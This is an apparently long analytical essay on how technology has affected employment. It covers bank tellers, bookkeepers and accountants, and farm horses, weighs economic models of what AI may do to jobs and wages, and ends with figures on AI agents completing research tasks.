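The first few years of the decline probably owe more to the 2008 financial crisis than to phone banking, although the timing seems to fit Oks's argument. The employer survey's figure of 608,000 tellers dates from May 2007, a month before the first iPhone went on sale, and the number began to fall soon after. But very few people can have been banking by phone in 2008.

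A bigger difficulty is that, according to Brookings, the country had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007. Over almost the same period the number of tellers fell by 22 percent, from 608,000 to 472,000. So about half of the total fall since the peak happened while branches stayed open with fewer tellers in each. Cash machines had been reducing the number of tellers per branch since the 1980s. Phones could still have caused this fall by keeping customers away from the counter, but so could card payments, better cash machines and banking on a home computer.

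The next 131,000 jobs disappeared between 2018 and 2023, and Oks's account fits this period better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now attributes the decline in branches to technological change, such as mobile cheque deposits. But the full-time series drops abruptly from 225,000 in 2020 to 173,000 in 2021, nearly a third of the total fall that Oks reports. The pandemic probably explains the timing. It suddenly gave people who could already bank by phone a strong reason to do so, and without the pandemic tellers might have kept their jobs for several more years.

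Online banking began well before the iPhone, and teller numbers rose as it spread, which suggests that a website alone was not enough to reduce them. People could check a balance or pay a bill on a home computer, but many Americans still received paper cheques and had to take them somewhere. A phone's camera let them deposit a cheque by photographing it. According to Brookings, the Check 21 Act of 2003 also helped make these deposits possible. "The iPhone" is therefore shorthand for a phone, a banking app and a change in the law.

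Mergers are the remaining possible cause. Craig's estimate of 1 to 2 percent is far too small to explain the loss of four tellers in ten, but it comes from acquisitions between 1984 and 1994, and banks may have closed more overlapping branches after later mergers. Comparing places that got fast mobile internet early with places that got it late would test Oks's claim better than national totals do. On this evidence, phones are probably the main reason teller employment has not recovered, but they don't explain the whole fall.

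Forecasters did badly during this period. In 1997 Craig reported that some analysts expected banks to cut another 20 percent of their jobs by the end of the following decade, but the number of tellers rose by more than a third between 1999 and 2007. In its 2010 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics correctly identified online and mobile banking as a threat to teller jobs but badly underestimated the effect. It expected the number of tellers to rise slightly, from 560,000 to 567,300 in 2020. By 2018 the number was already about 95,000 below the 2020 projection.

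It currently projects that the number of tellers will fall 13 percent, to 294,500 in 2035. That is about 1.4 percent a year, much slower than the 3.7 percent a year between 2010 and 2023. It expects the fall partly because improved cash machines and video kiosks will let each branch manage with fewer tellers.

### Does AI share the causes?

Tellers kept their jobs for as long as they did because cash machines left them part of the work, that work was still done in branches, and banks wanted more branches. An AI system that helps customer service agents answer questions also leaves the agents part of the work. Whether their employment falls then depends on demand for customer service.

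In customer service, wages are a large part of the cost, so the required elasticity is fairly low, about 1.4 if wages are 70 percent of the cost. But people contact a company when something has gone wrong, and cheaper service doesn't make that happen more often. Companies might increase demand by offering help at night or in more languages, or by making their phone numbers easier to find. But if AI lets each agent handle twice as many enquiries, the number that reach a human agent has to double to keep all the agents employed, which seems unlikely. Software is a more promising case, because many small businesses want their own programs but can't currently afford them. Demand there could easily grow faster than the price falls, at least until most of those businesses have what they need.

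The calculation works only if people still do some of the tasks. Bessen's model assumes that no occupation is completely automated, and in 2015 he wrote that it was hard to find an example of one that was. That assumption was reasonable for spreadsheets and cash machines. With AI agents that can handle an enquiry from the first message to the refund, a forecaster needs to find out whether it still holds. If the agent does everything, demand can grow tenfold without creating any jobs for people in that occupation.

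The economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes a related argument that AI may let customers do for themselves what they used to pay someone else to do, so a company can lose the work without automating it. Tellers lost work this way when customers began banking on their phones. A customer who checks a balance five times a day uses banking far more than one who queued at a counter once a week, but none of the extra use requires a teller. High demand protects an occupation only if customers still want the part of the service that its workers provide. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form or draft a complaint may be taking work from an occupation that has hardly begun to use AI.

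Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI will be transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. The history of bank tellers supports this well, since their number peaked 38 years after the first American cash machine. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of two American banks, found that managers also mattered, because the banks reorganised lower-skilled work around new technology in different ways, with different results for their tellers.

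The fall in 2021 suggests the opposite, because once customers had the phones and the apps, a shock could move a lot of work within a year. Self-service also avoids some of the delay that Kapoor and colleagues describe, since a customer can start using a chatbot without waiting for a company to reorganise. Their argument is therefore stronger for AI that firms have to build into their own procedures than for AI that the public can use directly.

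The teller case suggests that customer service employment could decline slowly while AI mainly helps agents with their work, or hold up for some years if companies decide to offer much more support. Once customers can settle most problems without an agent, a fall of 40 percent in about fifteen years, as happened to tellers, is a reasonable guess. It could happen faster because people already have the devices they need. The number of enquiries that still reach a person is a better indicator of employment than total enquiries, which may keep rising long after jobs have started to disappear.

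## What happened to bookkeepers and accountants after the spreadsheet?

People who want to reassure workers about AI also tell the story of the spreadsheet. It is fairer than the story about cash machines, because those who tell it usually admit that some workers lost out. In the popular version, spreadsheet software eliminated hundreds of thousands of bookkeeping clerk jobs and created even more jobs for accountants. The number of clerks in the United States did fall and the number of accountants rose, but the spreadsheet explains only part of either change. Some of the best-known figures are also wrong, and the number of accountants has since fallen.

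### What the software automated

A spreadsheet was originally a sheet of ledger paper, with a row for each item, such as rent, and a column for each month. Totals from one sheet went into others, so anyone who changed a figure had to recalculate everything that depended on it. Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati, told Levy (1984, *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*) that when a client asked what would happen if an interest rate rose from 15 to 18 percent, he had to redo the whole sheet on a calculator, and an employee then checked each figure. Work that had taken him 20 hours took 15 minutes with a spreadsheet program.

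Dan Bricklin thought of VisiCalc in 1978 as a student at Harvard Business School, and he and Bob Frankston released it in October 1979. *The Spreadsheet* (Winograd, 1996) explains that a cell could hold text, a number, or a formula that referred to other cells. If one cell holds a loan of $10,000, another holds the interest rate, and a third multiplies them, changing the rate from 15 to 18 percent raises the interest from $1,500 to $1,800 and updates every total that includes it. Lotus 1-2-3, which soon overtook VisiCalc, added macros, short programs that repeat a series of keystrokes. Microsoft Excel later did the same basic job.

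All three programs automated recalculation, which Levy describes as a chore for accountants, junior analysts and secretaries. But bookkeeping clerks spend much of their time recording transactions and checking them against bank statements, and accounting software took over more of that work than spreadsheets did. In the popular story, "the spreadsheet" therefore stands for several kinds of office software, much as "the iPhone" stands for several technologies in the story about tellers.

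As spreadsheets made recalculation easier, people wanted more of it. Executives who had made do with quarterly figures began to ask for monthly or daily ones, and Frankston noticed that managers who would once have guessed now felt obliged to run the numbers. Tellers mostly lacked this kind of elastic demand for their work. But accountants didn't get all of the extra work. At the insurer Connecticut Mutual, the chief financial officer took an Apple computer home one weekend and produced information that his experts had struggled to give him.

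### Where the popular numbers come from

The most widely quoted figures, 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants, come from the radio programme Planet Money. The economist Tim Harford repeated them in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* and in a newspaper column. Planet Money's broadcast on the subject, *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (Goldstein, 2015), tells the same story without the figures.

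Checking these claims requires combining several counts. The Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data* sorts the 1990 answers into the 2000 categories so that the two years can be compared. The household survey's figures for 1998 are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic origin*, and the employer survey's figure for accountants is in *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The latest numbers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* (2026) and O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

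| Count | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Accountants and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey, 1983 | | 1,105,000 |
| Census, 1990 | 1,795,000 | 1,488,000 |
| Household survey, 1998 | 1,726,000 | 1,616,000 |
| Census, 2000 | 1,759,000 | 1,763,000 |
| Employer survey, 2000 | | 863,000 |
| Latest official figure | 1,532,000 (2025) | 1,580,000 (2024) |

The two figures for accountants in 2000 differ by 900,000. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, but that can hardly explain the whole gap, so the two sources must also define accountants differently. Comparing the 1990 census with the 2000 employer survey would make it seem that four in ten accountants had lost their jobs.

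Planet Money's totals are plausible, since the household survey alone shows 511,000 more accountants in 1998 than in 1983. The timing is harder to reconcile with the story. In the 1990s, when spreadsheets were standard office equipment, the number of bookkeeping clerks fell by only 2 percent. The number of word processors and typists fell by 71 percent over the same decade, so office software could shrink an occupation quickly once people began doing the work themselves. FRED data show a sharper drop among full-time bookkeeping clerks, from 1,112,000 in 2000 to 978,000 in 2003, but this came more than twenty years after VisiCalc and coincided with a recession.

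Mr. 0x1's *AI Is Just Another Excel* gives a second, less reliable set of figures, which it credits to Morgan Stanley and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures show bookkeepers falling from 2.0 to 1.5 million between 1987 and 2000, accountants rising from 1.3 to 1.5 million, and "financial managers and analysts" rising from 600,000 to 1.5 million. But the census counted nearly 1.8 million bookkeeping clerks in 2000, and the official count is still slightly above 1.5 million today.

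The figure for managers and analysts is stranger. The 2000 census counted 957,000 financial managers and 62,000 financial analysts, only about a million in total. Replacing the financial analysts with the 556,000 *management* analysts, many of whom are business consultants, gives 1.51 million. The table's figure therefore probably includes the boom in management consulting as an effect of the spreadsheet. Some consultants do owe their jobs to the spreadsheet, but counting them all seems excessive. With occupational categories held constant, the number of financial managers rose by just 2 percent in the 1990s.

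Changes in statistical categories make long comparisons risky. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99* that the household survey's new categories, introduced in January 2003, caused "a complete break in comparability". In *Predicting AI job exposure*, the analyst Benedict Evans, who doubts that anyone can predict which jobs AI will affect, gives the example of "billing, posting and calculating machine operator", a category that appeared in the statistics for about a decade and then vanished. Many of these people may have gone on doing much the same work under another title.

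Semafor's *Workers need to figure out their 'real' job in AI age* (2026) reports a third claim from a talk by Evans, that the number of accountants grew by 60 percent in the decade after the invention of spreadsheet software. For that to be true of the 1980s, there must have been about 930,000 accountants in 1980. The household survey already found 1,105,000 in 1983. The sources don't match exactly, but if both are roughly right, nearly a third of the decade's growth came in its first three years. The spreadsheet came too late to have caused much of that early growth, because according to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants could throw away their paper pads only after Lotus 1-2-3 reached the market, a few years after VisiCalc.

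The economy was also growing. Between 1983 and 1998 the number of accountants rose by 46 percent and total employment by 30 percent. If accountants had only kept their share of the workforce, their number would still have risen by about 336,000, two-thirds of the actual increase. Evans adds that new accounting requirements led to a surge in the hiring of certified public accountants. A likely example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made public companies report on their internal financial controls. The spreadsheet may well have helped the profession grow, but it was responsible for considerably fewer than 600,000 jobs.

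Like the teller story, this one is often told without its later years. A Bloomberg analysis cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* found 340,000 fewer accountants than five years before, a loss of more than one in six. Yet employers were complaining of a shortage, and fewer people were taking the professional exam than at any time since 2006. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter found that accounting majors fell from 22 percent of undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14 percent in 2021, with most of the decline after about 2015. Students were turning away from accounting well before ChatGPT, so a falling number of accountants is not in itself evidence that AI is replacing them.

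### Does a machine take the easy tasks or the hard ones?

Even correct totals don't explain why software would hurt one occupation and help another. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect depends on which tasks a machine removes. Removing an occupation's simpler tasks leaves harder work, so pay rises and fewer people can enter the occupation. If the machine removes the expert tasks instead, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls.

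Their main example compares two clerical occupations that computers changed greatly between 1980 and 2018. The wages are hourly averages, adjusted for inflation.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−32%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |

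Accounting clerks stopped doing basic arithmetic and filing but still had to work out why two sets of records disagreed. Inventory clerks no longer calculated prices and stock levels, which had taken some training, though they continued to count and stack goods.

In Autor and Thompson's model, every worker has a level of expertise between 0 and 1 and can do any task at or below that level. Workers must do every task in their occupation that machines can't. If expertise is evenly distributed, 60 percent of workers qualify for an occupation whose hardest task requires 0.4. If machines can do everything up to 0.3, the same 60 percent qualify, but they can concentrate on the harder tasks, so they produce and earn more. Once machines can do everything up to 0.4, only generic tasks remain, such as packing boxes. Everyone now qualifies, newcomers enter the occupation, and the wage falls to that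 of other unskilled work.

This strict version of the model doesn't explain why the number of accounting clerks fell. If every clerk could already do the hardest task, removing the easy tasks wouldn't disqualify anyone. The model explains the decline better if some clerks did only the easy tasks, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the occupation that way. Entry-level clerks post transactions and add up accounts, while more advanced clerks check that the data are complete and accurate. Software that posts transactions may eliminate the junior jobs and leave the advanced ones intact.

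Clerks' average wage, then, rose partly because lower-paid clerks left. If ten clerks earn $10 an hour and ten earn $20, the average is $15. If eight of the lower-paid ones leave, the average rises to $18.33 without anyone getting a raise. Autor and Thompson also concede that employment may instead have fallen because clerks became so productive that businesses needed fewer of them. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand is elastic, but a forecaster would need to find out whether it is.

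The inventory half of the comparison has a more basic problem, which is that much of the 175 percent growth may come from a change in who counts as an inventory clerk. The household survey found only 452,000 stock and inventory clerks in 1998, fewer than Autor and Thompson's figure for 1980. The 2000 census used a broader category, "stock clerks and order fillers", and found 1,348,000. The 1990 census gives 1,319,000 when sorted into that category. Adding people who fill shelves and orders would probably also lower the average wage. Autor and Thompson did harmonise their categories over time, but their figures for 1980 and 2018 look like the old category and the new one. The growth of online shopping further complicates the comparison because it created many warehouse jobs.

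In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) tested their theory on 303 American occupations, not just bookkeepers and accountants. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018, and measured how expert a task was by how rare and specialised the words describing it were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to shrink, and those that lost expert tasks tended to grow. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that lost tasks overall employed fewer people. This is decent evidence that the kind of task matters, although changes in occupational categories could affect the figures for other occupations in the sample too.

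### Which accounting tasks does AI take?

The same task can be expert work in one occupation and routine in another. Sorting transactions into the right accounts takes skill for a bookkeeping clerk, but a senior accountant does it to prepare for work that needs more expertise. An AI system that sorts transactions well could therefore lower clerks' pay and raise accountants'. Early evidence suggests that accountants have mostly used AI for this task.

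Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI accounting tools. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that accountants who used generative AI supported more clients a week, finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner and spent 8.5 percent less time on routine back-office processing. Their firms' records also became 12 percent more detailed. In mid-2025 the accountants used the tools mainly for bookkeeping, and hardly at all for audits, tax strategy or valuation.

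Senior accountants gained more from AI than juniors. They stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while juniors tended to accept its answers even when they were marked as uncertain. This fits Autor and Thompson's account, in which the benefit goes to people who are good at the tasks that remain. But accountants who choose to use AI may already have been more efficient, so comparing them with non-users may overstate the software's effect.

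UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* (2026) describes a less encouraging study of larger companies. Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore, Stephen Glaeser and Jens Böke examined more than 76 million job postings from about 6,800 public companies between 2014 and 2023, looking for "AI specialists", people hired to combine AI skills with accounting. Each AI specialist was associated with about five fewer postings that required accounting skills, and about two fewer for traditional roles such as auditor or tax specialist. The two groups of postings probably overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together.

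Companies that used more AI in accounting also filed their annual reports about five days sooner and paid roughly $425,000 less for audits, with no meaningful change in how often they had to correct their accounts. These are correlations, and reorganising a finance department might lead a company both to hire an AI specialist and to cut other recruitment. Fewer job postings don't necessarily mean layoffs. AI specialists made up under 3 percent of postings in each area of accounting, so the effect on the whole profession was still modest.

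The two results would be compatible even if both studies had covered the same technology, though De la Parra and colleagues mostly studied AI from before ChatGPT. Choi and Xie measured how much each accountant could do, while De la Parra and colleagues measured how many accountants a company tried to hire. An accounting practice sells its services, so when its staff work faster it can look for more clients. A manufacturer needs only one set of annual accounts, however cheap they become, so it needs fewer accountants when they work faster.

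Suppose ten accountants serve 100 clients and AI lets each accountant handle a quarter more. The practice can take on 25 more clients or serve the same 100 with eight accountants. If the new clients come from a rival, the rival loses work, and total employment may fall even though everyone in the first practice is busy. Growth at firms that use AI is therefore weak evidence of growth in the profession, just as a bank's new branch was weak evidence that people wanted more banking. New jobs would be more likely to come from serving small businesses that could not previously afford an accountant.

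The employment data available in 2026 don't show a collapse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 6 percent between 2025 and 2035, to 1,446,800, and attributes the decline to software automation. Its projections from 2024 had the number of accountants rising by 5 percent over ten years. The gains and losses would largely fall to different people, because accountants typically need a bachelor's degree and few clerks can simply move up. Median pay in 2025 was $83,680 for accountants and $50,670 for clerks.

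Entry-level accounting jobs show signs of trouble. Fortune (2026) reported on data that the personnel software company BambooHR had collected from more than 2,000 companies up to February 2026. BambooHR's chief financial officer, Justin Judd, thought that new entry-level hires were quitting partly because AI had made their jobs unclear. Junior staff used to enter data and build the spreadsheets that senior colleagues analysed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have studied how AI affects workers of different ages, and Financial Accountant's *How AI may create a new accounting generation gap* draws the lesson that experienced accountants may benefit while beginners lose out. Firms that stop hiring beginners will save money for a while, but they will later have fewer experienced accountants to check the AI's work.

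The official forecast that employment of clerks will fall 6 percent in ten years looks too cautious. That is about 0.6 percent a year, hardly faster than the fall of roughly 0.5 percent a year between the 1990 census and 2025. Software in that period could follow explicit rules, but clerks still had to resolve the discrepancies that required some judgment. AI learns from examples and can do part of that work too, so a fall of 20 or 30 percent by 2035 would not be surprising.

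Accountants have more protection than bookkeepers for now, but the spreadsheet is a poor guide to how long it will last. Spreadsheets left judgment to people because nobody could write it down as a formula. Autor and Thompson point out that AI doesn't need the formula. If AI learns to do audits and tax planning well, it will take over accountants' expert tasks. In Autor and Thompson's model, pay then falls and more people enter the occupation. Both their model and Bessen's assume that people always keep some of the tasks. If that assumption is wrong, accountants could lose their jobs as well as their high pay.

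## Why did horses lose their work, and are people in the same position?

Bank tellers and bookkeepers kept part of their work for decades after machines arrived, but horses eventually lost nearly all of theirs. Engines came to do every job horses had done, factories could build engines cheaply, and a horse cost its owner money even when idle. Companies can also add AI systems quickly, although AI cannot yet do everything people do. People have some advantages horses lacked, but these protect people's incomes better than their jobs.

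### How many horses were there?

Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) puts the peak number of horses and mules on American farms at 26.7 million, in 1918. By 1960 fewer than 3 million were left. In a popular account, Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe a fall of nearly 88 percent, from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, but those figures give 86 percent. A fall of 88 percent to 3 million needs a starting point of 25 million, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee probably took the percentage from a later, higher count.

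In *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht says the number of horses rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. The 1920 figure seems to include animals in cities and mines. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate of 2.1 million horses living off farms that year, and subtracting them leaves 25.2 million, slightly below the farm peak two years earlier. Albrecht's 1960 figure, however, covers only farms. Commonweal's figure of 4.5 million for 1959 is too high to be consistent with the others, perhaps because it includes riding horses kept off farms.

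| Account | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee | 21 million (1900) | 3 million (1960) | 86% |
| Commonweal | 20 million (1915) | 4.5 million (1959) | 78% |
| Economic Forces | 27.3 million (1920) | 3 million (1960) | 89% |
| Olmstead and Rhode | 26.7 million (1918) | under 3 million (1960) | 89% |

All four accounts describe a collapse, but it was much faster off farms than on them, which national totals don't show. The number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The second figure is a rough estimate, but the cropland used to feed these animals also shrank by 86 percent between 1915 and 1930, from 14 million acres to 2 million. The cropland that fed farm animals shrank by only 20 percent in the same period. City horses mostly pulled things along roads, which cars and trucks could soon do. Farm horses did a wider range of work,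 and tractors took over one task at a time.

### Why railways left horses in work and tractors did not

Railways quickly replaced horses on long journeys. The number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station, and horses were the only practical way to move most of them. Railways therefore replaced horses on one task but probably increased demand for them overall. In the United States, demand for horses also came from farmers, who kept harvesting more land until 1920, and from growing cities, which needed cabs and omnibuses.

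The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were huge. They could plough but couldn't work between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The Farmall of 1924 was the first that could do both, and it could also power the equipment it towed. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

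Their estimates of pulling power, based largely on census data, show the change by decade.

| Year | Animal power on farms (million horsepower) | Tractor power (million horsepower) | Tractors' share of power | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 19.5 | | | |
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% | 4% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% | 14% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 23% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% | 47% |
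| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% | 72% (1959) |

In 1940, fewer than half of farms had a tractor, but tractors already supplied two-thirds of farm power. About four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules.

Economists disagree about what set the pace at which tractors replaced horses. Olmstead and Rhode compared states between 1920 and 1959 and found that 10 percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 percent. Growth in farm size, which was itself partly due to tractors letting one family work more land, explains only 8 percent of the tractor's spread. Cheaper tractors and fuel, relative to farm wages, explain another 22 percent. Most of the rest came from changes that affected all states at once, such as better tractors and wider knowledge of them.

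Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, give more weight to wages. They argue that horses, which take a lot of human labour to drive and look after, became unprofitable for farmers only once wages had risen. They also show that a simple economic model predicts the slow adoption of tractors without assuming that farmers were stubborn or badly informed. The two explanations are compatible, since changes that affected all states at once could include some effects of rising wages.

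As tractors spread, farmers wanted fewer horses and less feed, so the price of both fell. By 1925, a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 price, after inflation. The lower prices kept horses competitive for a while, much as a pay cut can postpone a layoff.

Breeders began producing fewer foals when a grown horse sold for less than it cost to raise, before most farmers had given up their horses. The total number of farm horses and mules peaked in 1918, but the number old enough to work kept rising until 1923. A forecaster who watched only the working animals would have noticed the decline five years late. New trainees and entry-level hires are the equivalent of foals in a human occupation, so their numbers may fall before total employment does.

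### Leontief's prediction

Leontief made his comparison in 1983, soon after US unemployment had passed 10 percent. In a passage that Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote, he wrote that the role of humans in production was "bound to diminish in the same way that the role of horses" had. The AI researcher Andy Jones has since revived the comparison in his essay *Horses*.

Unemployment then fell, and except for a spell in 2020 it has stayed below its 1982 peak. Total employment grew by tens of millions. Median pay has risen since 1979 after adjusting for inflation, but only modestly.

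This is a poor record for a forecast, but computers in 1983 could do very little of what employers pay people for. Someone who predicted when the railways arrived that horses would lose their work would have been wrong for most of a century before being right. It is more useful to ask what conditions would make human labour lose its value.

### What limits a wage?

Suppose an hour of AI costs *r* dollars and does as much of some task as a person does in *k* hours. An employer can then replace an hour of human work for *r*/*k* dollars, and has no reason to pay a person more than that. If *k* is the same for every task, AI and people are perfect substitutes, and a person can't raise that limit by changing jobs. If *k* varies, people can earn the most at tasks where AI's advantage is smallest.

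Suppose that in an hour a person can produce one unit of computer code or one unit of advice, while an AI can produce 1,000 units of code or two units of advice. The AI gives up 500 units of code for each unit of advice it produces, and the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in advice, despite being worse at both tasks.

Now suppose computing is scarce, and customers will buy all the code that AI can write at $1 a unit. An hour of AI can earn $1,000 from code, so nobody will use it to give advice for less than $500 a unit. A human adviser can charge up to $500 an hour if enough customers want advice at that price. If companies then build data centres until an hour of AI costs $2, AI can supply advice for $1 a unit, so the adviser can't charge more than $1 an hour.

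| | Scarce computing | Cheap computing |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of AI | $1,000 | $2 |
| Most a person can earn from an hour of coding | $1 | $0.002 |
| Most a person can earn from an hour of advice | $500 | $1 |

Comparative advantage is the same in both columns. It determines which job the person should do, while the price of computing limits the person's pay. People who argue that comparative advantage will protect workers often assume the number of machines is fixed, but manufacturers can build more. In January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of the Fordson tractor from $625 to $395, and by 1929 American farms had about a million tractors.

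The adviser's wage is only $1 an hour, but prices have fallen too. An hour's wage now buys one unit of advice or 500 units of code, while an hour of work without AI would have produced only one unit of either. The adviser becomes poorer only if they need things that cheap computing doesn't make cheap, such as food and housing. If those cost $5 for every hour worked, the adviser can't live on the wage.

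A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, land that could have fed people or cattle instead. Tractors made feed cheaper, but a horse still needed a stable and someone's time. According to Olmstead and Rhode, tractors were the reason American farmers spent 760 million fewer hours looking after draft animals in 1944 than they had around 1920.

### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

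In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. He divides work into two kinds. Growth depends on "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, while the economy can keep growing without more "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or the arts.

As computing expands, AI takes on all the bottleneck work. If only people did one of these tasks, its output would stay roughly fixed and hold back everything else. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which does not require both sides to specialise. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, as AI would be, it can produce both goods and set their relative price.

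Suppose AI needs α units of computing to reproduce an hour of someone's work, and each unit adds *A* dollars to output. In the model, if AI also does the person's most computationally demanding task, their hourly wage settles at *A* × α for that task. In the earlier example, AI needs half an hour to match an hour of human advice, so the limit is half the value AI produces in an hour. People in supplementary jobs that AI doesn't do earn less than it would cost to automate those jobs, because otherwise someone would automate them.

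Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero, even if wages don't fall. If all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing and machines supply 900, labour gets at most 10 percent of income. When machines supply 9,900, it gets at most 1 percent.

Restrepo also argues that wages as a whole can't end up lower than they were before AI. He imagines a representative group of workers leaving the AI economy and producing everything the old way. They would earn at least what they used to. If that were more than they earn with AI, moving them out would increase total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

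Restrepo acknowledges that the argument depends on human skill and computing being the only scarce resources. People who go back to the old way of producing food need land, and they may have to outbid data centres or solar farms for it. He expects this problem to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and he shows that wages and returns to land combined would still rise. But the gains could go to landowners, so tenants might still be unable to pay their rent.

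A total also doesn't show individual losses. If better software, rather than more computing power, determines the pace of automation, people take a sudden pay cut when AI learns to do their last remaining task. This is a serious risk for anyone whose skills are useful in only one occupation.

Computing still looks scarce on Restrepo's figures. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁵ or more, so eight billion brains have at least 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. But this comparison may badly overstate how much computing AI needs, since a pocket calculator does long division better than any brain with a tiny fraction of the capacity.

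### Why people may fare better than horses

Albrecht's main reply in Economic Forces is that horses basically had one job, while people work in every part of the economy. Demand for human labour would disappear only if none of the money people spend paid for human work at any point in the supply chain. Leontief himself developed the method for tracing spending this way. If AI took over 85 percent of spending entirely, and human labour made up 30 percent of the rest, labour would still receive 4.5 percent of the total (0.15 × 0.30).

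However, showing that labour's share of income will stay above zero doesn't show that workers will fare better than horses did. About 11 percent of the peak number of horses were still on farms in 1960. If labour receives 60 percent of income today, a fall to 4.5 percent would reduce total pay unless the economy grew more than thirteenfold. Albrecht admits that his minimum isn't large, and he rightly distinguishes a falling share of income from falling demand for workers.

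The history of the tractor is better evidence for his reply, because tractors replaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of at least 1.72 million farm workers, equal to 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. People who left farming could work in factories, shops and offices, while horses had no other work to move to. Tractors couldn't do those other jobs, but AI may learn a displaced worker's next job too, perhaps before the worker has finished training for it.

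Another reason for optimism is that people spend more on services as they get richer. Economic Forces cites a finding that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of the long shift in spending from farm goods to manufactures and then services. Albrecht also notes that labour receives 67 percent of the value added in the most software-intensive industries, against 55 percent in the least. That comparison is weaker evidence, because industries that buy a lot of software may employ expensive specialists.

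The economist Philip Trammell, whose objection Albrecht discusses, expects AI to keep inventing products that compete with human services. Original Coca-Cola once had half the American soda market, but its share fell below 20 percent as more drinks became available, even though many people still liked it. Human services could lose market share in the same way without anyone coming to dislike them.

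A machine can't compete directly for work that customers want a person to do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee think this is the strongest reason to expect that human work will survive, and they mention teachers, therapists and sports coaches. Restrepo doubts that the preference will last once AI is good enough, since parents are unlikely to refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacks a human touch. He is probably right about diagnosis, but few people would pay to watch two robots play tennis.

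Horses offer some support for this hope. The United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, more than it had on farms in 1960, and people kept almost all of them for recreation. Demand for actual horses had grown as Americans became richer. Even so, the number was only a fifth of the 1918 peak, so a similar recovery for people would leave most of them without work.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also note that people, unlike horses, own capital, vote and can revolt. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014, from a fund built on oil revenue. A country could do the same with the profits from AI. Most people now own too little to live on. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns about 5 percent of its wealth.

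These replies mostly concern how people could live without jobs, not how many jobs will remain. The main exception is that voters could restrict automation. People's spending doesn't guarantee work for other people either. As Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out, demand for transport has grown enormously in the past century but has created almost no work for horses.

Political power may also depend partly on work. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but would barely be affected if they did so in a world where AI could do everything. Strikes would then achieve very little. This seems a strong reason for people to secure a share of the income from AI while employers still need them.

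### How much of the work can AI do now?

AI's advantage over people is still very uneven, even within one occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's AI agents do its researchers' work. In October 2026, the agents completed without human help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

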